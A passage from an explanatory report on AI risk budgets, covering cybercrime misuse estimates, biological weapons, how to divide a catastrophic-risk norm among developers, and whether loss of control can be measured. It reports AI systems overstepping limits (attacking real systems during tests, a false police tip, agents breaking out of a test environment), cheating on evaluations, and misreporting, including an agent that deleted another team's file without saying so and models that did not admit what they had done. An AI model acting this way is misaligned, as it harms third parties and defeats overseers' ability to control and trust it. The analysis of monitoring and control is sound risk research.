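The factors and most of the other inputs are guesses the team chose to illustrate the method. It fitted the ten pathways to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result rises or falls in proportion to that estimate. The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders and applies the higher success rate only to additional attempts. If existing phishers' success rate also rose from 10 to 12 per cent, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion.

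The total depends little on the ability that prompted the concern, which is attacking company networks. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on such a network in 6 of 10 tries. The calculation still gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completed it, because most of the assumed harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and fraudulent emails.

A total in dollars also hides the class C attacks. Only two of the ten pathways cause more than $1 billion in damage per successful attack on average. The team's inputs imply that AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year across those two pathways. These added attacks contribute about $10 million, or one part in 7,000 of the total, but their rate is 44 times one developer's share for cyberattacks in the invented norm. The same inputs imply about seven attacks of this size a year without AI, so one more every 380 years would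 go unnoticed.

At the other extreme, the phishing figures imply 1.9 million additional victims a year. If losing $10,000 counts as serious harm, that is more than 1,000 times the norm's entire share for misuse. The norm would have to exclude financial harm from class A or give it a separate, much higher limit.

Anterola and colleagues make only modest claims for their figures. They conclude that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of additional harm a year across their whole range for cybercrime damage, and that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring the harm below that amount. Their proposed minimum threshold does not depend on the dollar estimate. Developers would have to add safeguards as soon as a model can complete the simulated attack with a fixed computing budget and a set number of tries. Outsiders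 could check whether a model has reached this threshold, and the same threshold would apply to every developer, which suits the problem of attackers moving between developers better than giving each developer a separate share.

### Open weights

A factor of 2 is a rough way to represent open weights. It accounts for the added exposure when anyone can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automatic tools. But the developer also loses the means to manage its share of the risk budget, which the factor leaves out, because it can't count conversations, block an attacker or withdraw the model after the first serious incident.

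A hosted model with a yearly misuse risk of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ uses up its share one year at a time, and the developer can stop offering it. If people keep using an open model for ten years at the same yearly risk, its release commits 1.2 × 10⁻³ at once, which is more than the yearly class C limit for all developers combined. One option is to count the expected lifetime risk against the developer's share on the day of release.

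A commenter on SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* objects that rating only the leading companies leaves out the open-source community, whose risk the commenter expects to grow faster than any responsible company's. A norm shared among five developers also leaves out a sixth that publishes its model weights without taking part.

### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same structure but give no number. An attack has to pass six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage. AI already helps a great deal with information, but this changes the overall probability little as long as laboratory skill and physical access remain the main obstacles.

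That reassurance is weaker than it looks. An attacker may have several ways past a stage and needs only one. If two independent routes each work 10 per cent of the time, the stage succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent,

so an analyst who modelled one route would underestimate it by almost half. Automated laboratories and biological design tools are also eroding the physical obstacles.

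The deeper problem is a lack of data. Modern attempts at sophisticated attacks are so rare that their frequency is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the number of victims is hypothetical. Cybersecurity analysts can use past records to correct a bad estimate, but no such records exist here. Controlled trials only partly fill the gap. A study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the language models of the time. In Anthropic's later trials, experts writing laboratory protocols scored nearly twice as high with one model and improved slightly less with its successor, but the samples were small.

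In the invented norm, the risk of biological attacks would have to fit within the other half of the misuse share, 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year for each developer. A regulator could set that limit, but no developer could show that it meets it. The regulator could more easily enforce required safeguards, and could keep the number as a reminder that part of the total risk budget is already allocated.

### Dividing the total among developers

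Each developer's one-fifth share follows only from the assumption that there are five developers. Equal shares are easy to administer, but they give a developer with 5 million users the same allowance as one with 500 million, which is 100 times as much per user. Shares proportional to users would be fairer for AI failures, but they make less sense for catastrophic misuse, because a very capable model with few users may be more dangerous than a weak one with many.

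Bank regulation offers another possible key. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety buffers for AI systems, modelled on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. It scores a model as

training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A value of 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far. A coordinator recalculates the score when a model spreads to more users, and very capable models keep a minimum reach score even if the developer has isolated them.

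The scores work better for setting safeguards than for dividing a budget. Proportional shares would give the most dangerous model the largest allowance, much as the railway targets gave the most lenient limits to the countries with the worst records. A model's score also depends on which other models exist. If a new system is twice as autonomous as the previous leader and reaches twice as many people, the older model's values could fall from 1 to 0.5 each and its score to a quarter, although it is as dangerous as before. The paper presents this adjustment as a strength because it keeps attention on the systems that currently matter most. It is a defect when dividing a fixed total, because every model's score can stay the same while the combined risk grows.

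If a sixth company enters and receives the same 2 × 10⁻⁴ as the other five, the total rises to 1.2 × 10⁻³, a fifth above the limit. If all six split the original total equally, each gets 1.67 × 10⁻⁴, and the number of trials needed for the cyberattack share rises from 50 million to 60 million. The five existing developers would have to produce that extra evidence even though their models had not changed. They would therefore have good reason to oppose the newcomer, and could make a respectable argument on safety grounds.

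A reserve would reduce this problem. If the first five developers received 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ each, a quarter of the total would remain, enough for one newcomer to get a full share and a second to get part of one. Developers could also sell unused shares, but a seller may look safe only because attackers are temporarily targeting others. If every developer gets an equal share, a company could double its allowance by splitting into two, just as an analyst can double the permitted risk by listing one accident as two.

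All of these rules need an authority that can refuse a share, and none exists. According to Anterola and colleagues, no legal instrument enforces even their simpler common threshold, because California penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks. They see the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 as possible ways to enforce it. Either could bind developers within its reach, but the limit of 10⁻³ covers everyone, and a model released by a developer outside that reach would use part of it without approval.

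## Whether loss of control can have a share

The invented norm allows each developer 6 × 10⁻⁵ loss-of-control events a year, or one in 16,700 years. No such event is on record. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 50,000 deployment-years (one deployment-year is one model in service for a year) without an event to show that it stays within its share.

### Why a million copies are not a million trials

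Developers run many copies of each model, but all the copies have the same learned parameters and therefore the same flaws. A million copies running for a year would supply a million years of evidence only if each could go wrong independently, so running many copies doesn't make 50,000 years of evidence easy to collect.

Suppose 1 new model in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that causes loss of control in its first year, and the other 999 never cause it. The chance of loss of control that year is then 1 in 1,000, whether the developer runs ten copies or 10 million. A year without loss of control shows that this model doesn't have the flaw, but it is only one observation of how often the developer's training produces the flaw. If the flaw instead needs a trigger, such as a new tool or an opportunity that hasn't come up yet, the year doesn't even show that this model is free of it, because every copy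 could behave well for a long time and then fail in the same week.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Paganini (2026) reports in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* that all four incidents stemmed from the same mistake by a testing partner, which had accidentally left the models connected to the internet. An analyst who treated every run as independent would have counted that one mistake as several events.

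Counting models makes more sense than counting copies. If a developer releases two models a year, its share is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per model, and it would need to release 100,000 models without an event to show that it stays within that share. Five developers could reach that number in 10,000 years by pooling their records, but only if their models were alike.

Successive models aren't alike either, because each is usually more capable than the last. A model that never escaped control may have been unable to, so its record is little evidence about a successor that can. Even if the models were alike, the record would be weak evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past successes, an observer who began with no opinion and then saw 20 models without a loss of control would still put the chance that the next one causes it at 1 in 22, which is 1,500 times the share per model.

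### An overspend that nobody can correct

When a car maker exceeds its share for pedestrian collisions, it can slow its cars down and do better the next year. Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible harm removes this feedback, which older industries relied on to improve gradually. They add that an AI system might hide dangerous abilities or get round restrictions on its use, in which case there would be no warning signs either.

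Irreversibility also makes the year a poor exposure unit. The loss-of-control shares of all five developers add up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Over a century, the probability of at least one event would be

1 − (1 − 3 × 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 per cent,

and it would keep rising for as long as the limit stayed in force. For accidents that people can recover from, this is just what a rate means. For an event with no afterwards, the figure that matters is the probability that it ever happens.

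A regulator could fix that figure instead, say at 1 in 1,000 for all developers combined and for all time. At 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, developers would use it up in a little over three years. The total would last indefinitely only if the yearly limits shrank, for example by starting at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and halving every year. Each generation of models would have to be much safer than the one before, despite being more capable.

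The share is also flawed because it treats all losses of control as equally bad. Class C starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and has no upper limit, so a runaway system that people contain after months of expensive work counts the same as one they never contain. HSE's line for chemical sites, if extended far beyond the accidents it was drawn for, would allow an accident with a million deaths once in 100 million years. A share of one event in 16,700 years could therefore be reasonable only for the mildest cases.

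### What precursor events can measure

Nobody can count loss of control itself, so the obvious substitute is to count lesser events that might lead to it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds, in which Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

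Such events are easy to miss. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for broken rules might have missed the tip.

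The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts come to about 1 in 120 million, but all four happened in tests built by one partner. In July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity testing. Four incidents in that many would be about 1 in 35,000, a rate 3,400 times as high. Neither rate applies to ordinary use. The models ran without the safeguards that released products have, which makes the rate too high. They had also been told that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour may not show how they would treat a target they believed was real.

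Cheating on tasks happens often enough to measure properly. Gray Swan classifies it as loss of control in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

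Like other errors, cheating may cluster in a few kinds of task. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent.

Results also differ between tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating in cybersecurity tests if it left the permitted scope or took a prohibited action. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives rates of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with the highest based on 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The models did not always admit what they had done when researchers asked, and their written reasoning did not reveal every case either.

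To turn such a rate into a share, an analyst needs the fraction of precursor events that end in loss of control. Say that a developer's agents carry out a billion tasks a year and cheat in 0.8 per cent of them. The developer keeps to its share only if each act of cheating leads to loss of control with a probability of at most

6 × 10⁻⁵ / 8 million = 7.5 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 1 in 130 billion. At 62.8 per cent, the figure would be about 1 in 10 trillion. Nobody knows whether the true fraction is above or below either number, or whether it is more than zero.

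There is also no reason to expect the fraction to stay constant. AISI warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage, so the consequences could grow even if models cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If a new model cheats a tenth as often but each act is 1,000 times as likely to escalate, the risk rises a hundredfold even though the precursor count falls.

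There is some evidence that the minor and serious behaviour are related. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also mentions a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This evidence is a reason to count cheating, but the missing fraction is still unknown.

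Åsljung could extrapolate from near-collisions to collisions because both lie on one scale, the time left before a crash becomes unavoidable. A similar scale for AI might run from breaking a rule to entering an outside system, hiding the intrusion, and finally resisting every attempt at shutdown. Analysts have data for the lower steps, but a system capable of the last step might also be capable of leaving no trace of the earlier ones, so the trend could look harmless until the system reached that last step.

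### What experts believe

When no frequencies exist, analysts can ask people to estimate probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

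The risk closest to loss of control is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of people. On average, the experts gave it a 9 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures, and about 17 per cent if they took none beyond current practice. Spread evenly over five years, 9 per cent becomes

1 − 0.91^(1/5) ≈ 1.9 per cent a year.

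Saeri and colleagues also cite forecasting tournaments, which estimated the probability of a far larger catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The table converts these estimates to yearly figures, assuming that they also cover five years. It compares them with the combined share of all five developers because the estimates are for AI in general.

| Estimate | Event | Probability per year | Multiple of the combined share |
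|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, current practice | Over a million deaths or $100 billion | 3.7% | 120 |
| Experts, practical measures | Over a million deaths or $100 billion | 1.9% | 60 |
| Tournaments, highest | About 800 million deaths | 0.07% | 2.3 |
| Tournaments, lowest | About 800 million deaths | 0.002% | 0.07 |
| Invented norm | 50 deaths or $1 billion | 0.03% | 1 |

Whether loss of control can fit within its share of the budget depends almost entirely on whose forecast is right. If the experts are right, practical measures would halve the risk, but the norm requires cutting it by a factor of more than 100. If the lowest forecast is right, loss of control might already be within its share, although that forecast leaves out every catastrophe with fewer deaths.

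There are good reasons not to read the higher figures as frequencies. Saeri and colleagues call them summaries of belief, not calibrated rates, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more about it than their colleagues. Even assuming practical measures were taken, the panel gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Respondents seem to have put a few percentage points in the most severe category out of habit, rather than estimating each risk separately.

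The survey's scale was also too coarse for this purpose. One point meant 1 per cent over five years, but the combined share for that period is 0.15 per cent, so an expert who believed that developers exactly met the norm would have had to enter a fraction of a point. Averaging the answers adds a further distortion. If nine experts in ten say 0.1 per cent and the tenth says 90, the average is about 9 per cent, which none of them believes. In the survey, the experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. Some thought misalignment implausible with current kinds of AI, while others expected it to be rapidly catastrophic if it occurred.

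The low forecasts can't be checked either, so none of this shows that they are right. Saeri and colleagues observe that many risk governance systems would class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That judgement would hold even if the experts' 9 per cent were ten times too high, because the yearly risk would still be six times the combined share.

### Building the probability from steps

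Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for accidents too rare to observe. They break a scenario into steps and combine the probabilities of those steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns this method into a workbook for general-purpose AI. Assessors go through a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature alone were as strong as it could plausibly be. They then write out the chain of events that would lead to the harm.

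Each scenario gets one of six levels of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, which run from odds better than 1 in 10 to odds worse than 1 in a trillion. To choose the band, assessors estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. For loss of control, an invented chain might be

Suppose there is a 1/100 chance that the model has a harmful aim, a 1/10 chance that it acts on the aim that year, a 1/10 chance that monitoring misses it, and a 1/10 chance that nobody can stop it afterwards. The probability of loss of control is then 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁵ per year.

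This is within the share of 6 × 10⁻⁵. If each of the four factors were three times as high, the result would be 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than 13 times the share. Errors of that size would not be surprising with estimates this rough. The factors also depend on one another, because a model capable enough to resist shutdown is probably better at evading the monitor too. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

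The workbook doesn't produce a total to compare with a budget. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the main result is the highest level that any scenario reached. That prevents harmless scenarios from diluting a dangerous one. But a system with fifty separate routes to loss of control, each at 10⁻⁵ a year, would get the same highest level as a system with one such route, although its total of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is eight times the share. A second output counts the scenarios in each cell of the table, so an analyst could try to add up the risks. The total could be too low because the method samples hazards and may not find them all, or too high because its categories can overlap and count the same risk twice.

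The workbook is mainly useful for exposing assumptions. Assessors have to write down their evidence for each step and say how much the result depends on it. If they disagree, they compare reasons, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems justified. A critic can then challenge a particular estimate, such as the 1 in 10 for monitoring, which is impossible when a developer says only that the overall risk is low. The workbook was an early version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, so little is known about how closely different teams would agree.

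### A share, a separate limit or an argument

One response is to give loss of control a numerical share anyway. If the norm left it out, developers could divide the whole class C limit between failures and misuse. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance makes any later weakening visible. The objection is that readers may trust the figure more than they should. A manager who reads "6 × 10⁻⁵" in a safety document could easily mistake it for a finding.

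Giving loss of control a share of the budget also encourages developers to trade one risk for another. Under the norm, each developer has a budget of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for misuse and 6 × 10⁻⁵ for loss of control. If better filters halved a developer's misuse risk, an ordinary budget would let it double its risk of losing control without exceeding the total, even though people can recover from the misuse harm and may not recover from a loss of control.

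A separate absolute limit would forbid this. Safety engineering already has requirements that reductions in risk elsewhere cannot offset. Ziosi and colleagues cite "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal, and the FAA bans single failures that would be catastrophic, however improbable they are. Such a rule works for aircraft because an inspector can trace what each failure would do. Loss of control is an outcome, which nobody can inspect in advance, and a limit of zero would rule out any model that could conceivably cause it. Proving that a model meets a limit above zero is as hard as proving that it stays within a share of the budget. An absolute limit could also block worthwhile measures, such as an AI monitor that reads every conversation. The monitor might cut misuse tenfold, but its wide access would slightly increase the damage it could do if it went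 wrong.

The remaining option is to set no number and require the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list the usual grounds: the model is unable to do the harm, other measures would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to try. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report independently. The full text, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), excludes threats in which people intend the harm, so a deliberate release would count as misuse.

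A reader can find specific errors in an argument of this kind. If it claims that models can't reach the internet during tests and one does, that claim is false. The same discovery wouldn't disprove a stated frequency of once in 16,700 years. But "very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 to one reader and 1 in a million to another, and nobody can add it to other risks to get a total.

Doubts about the argument also reintroduce numbers, as they do for a program that probably has no faults. If a reviewer is 99.9 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and a sound argument means no risk, the developer stays within its share only if the chance of losing control that year would be at most 6 per cent were the argument wrong. The doubt is harder to dismiss when the model could interfere with the evidence. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access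 within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

Current practice is closest to this last option, but the measures needed to support the arguments are often missing. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and found that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

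Combining the three approaches is easier than choosing one. A regulator could subtract a fixed amount from the class C limit for loss of control, leaving less to divide between failures and misuse, and forbid anyone to transfer that amount. Developers would have to meet stated conditions rather than prove that they stay within the amount, and they would lose permission to continue if certain precursor events occurred. Anthropic voluntarily took a similar step after the false police tip, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

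The choice of trigger would matter more than the size of the reserve. If any act of cheating triggered a halt, even the model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs would never be in service. If the trigger were successful resistance to shutdown, the halt might come too late. Unauthorised entry into an outside system lies between the two. It is rare enough to justify a halt, and people have so far been able to investigate it afterwards.
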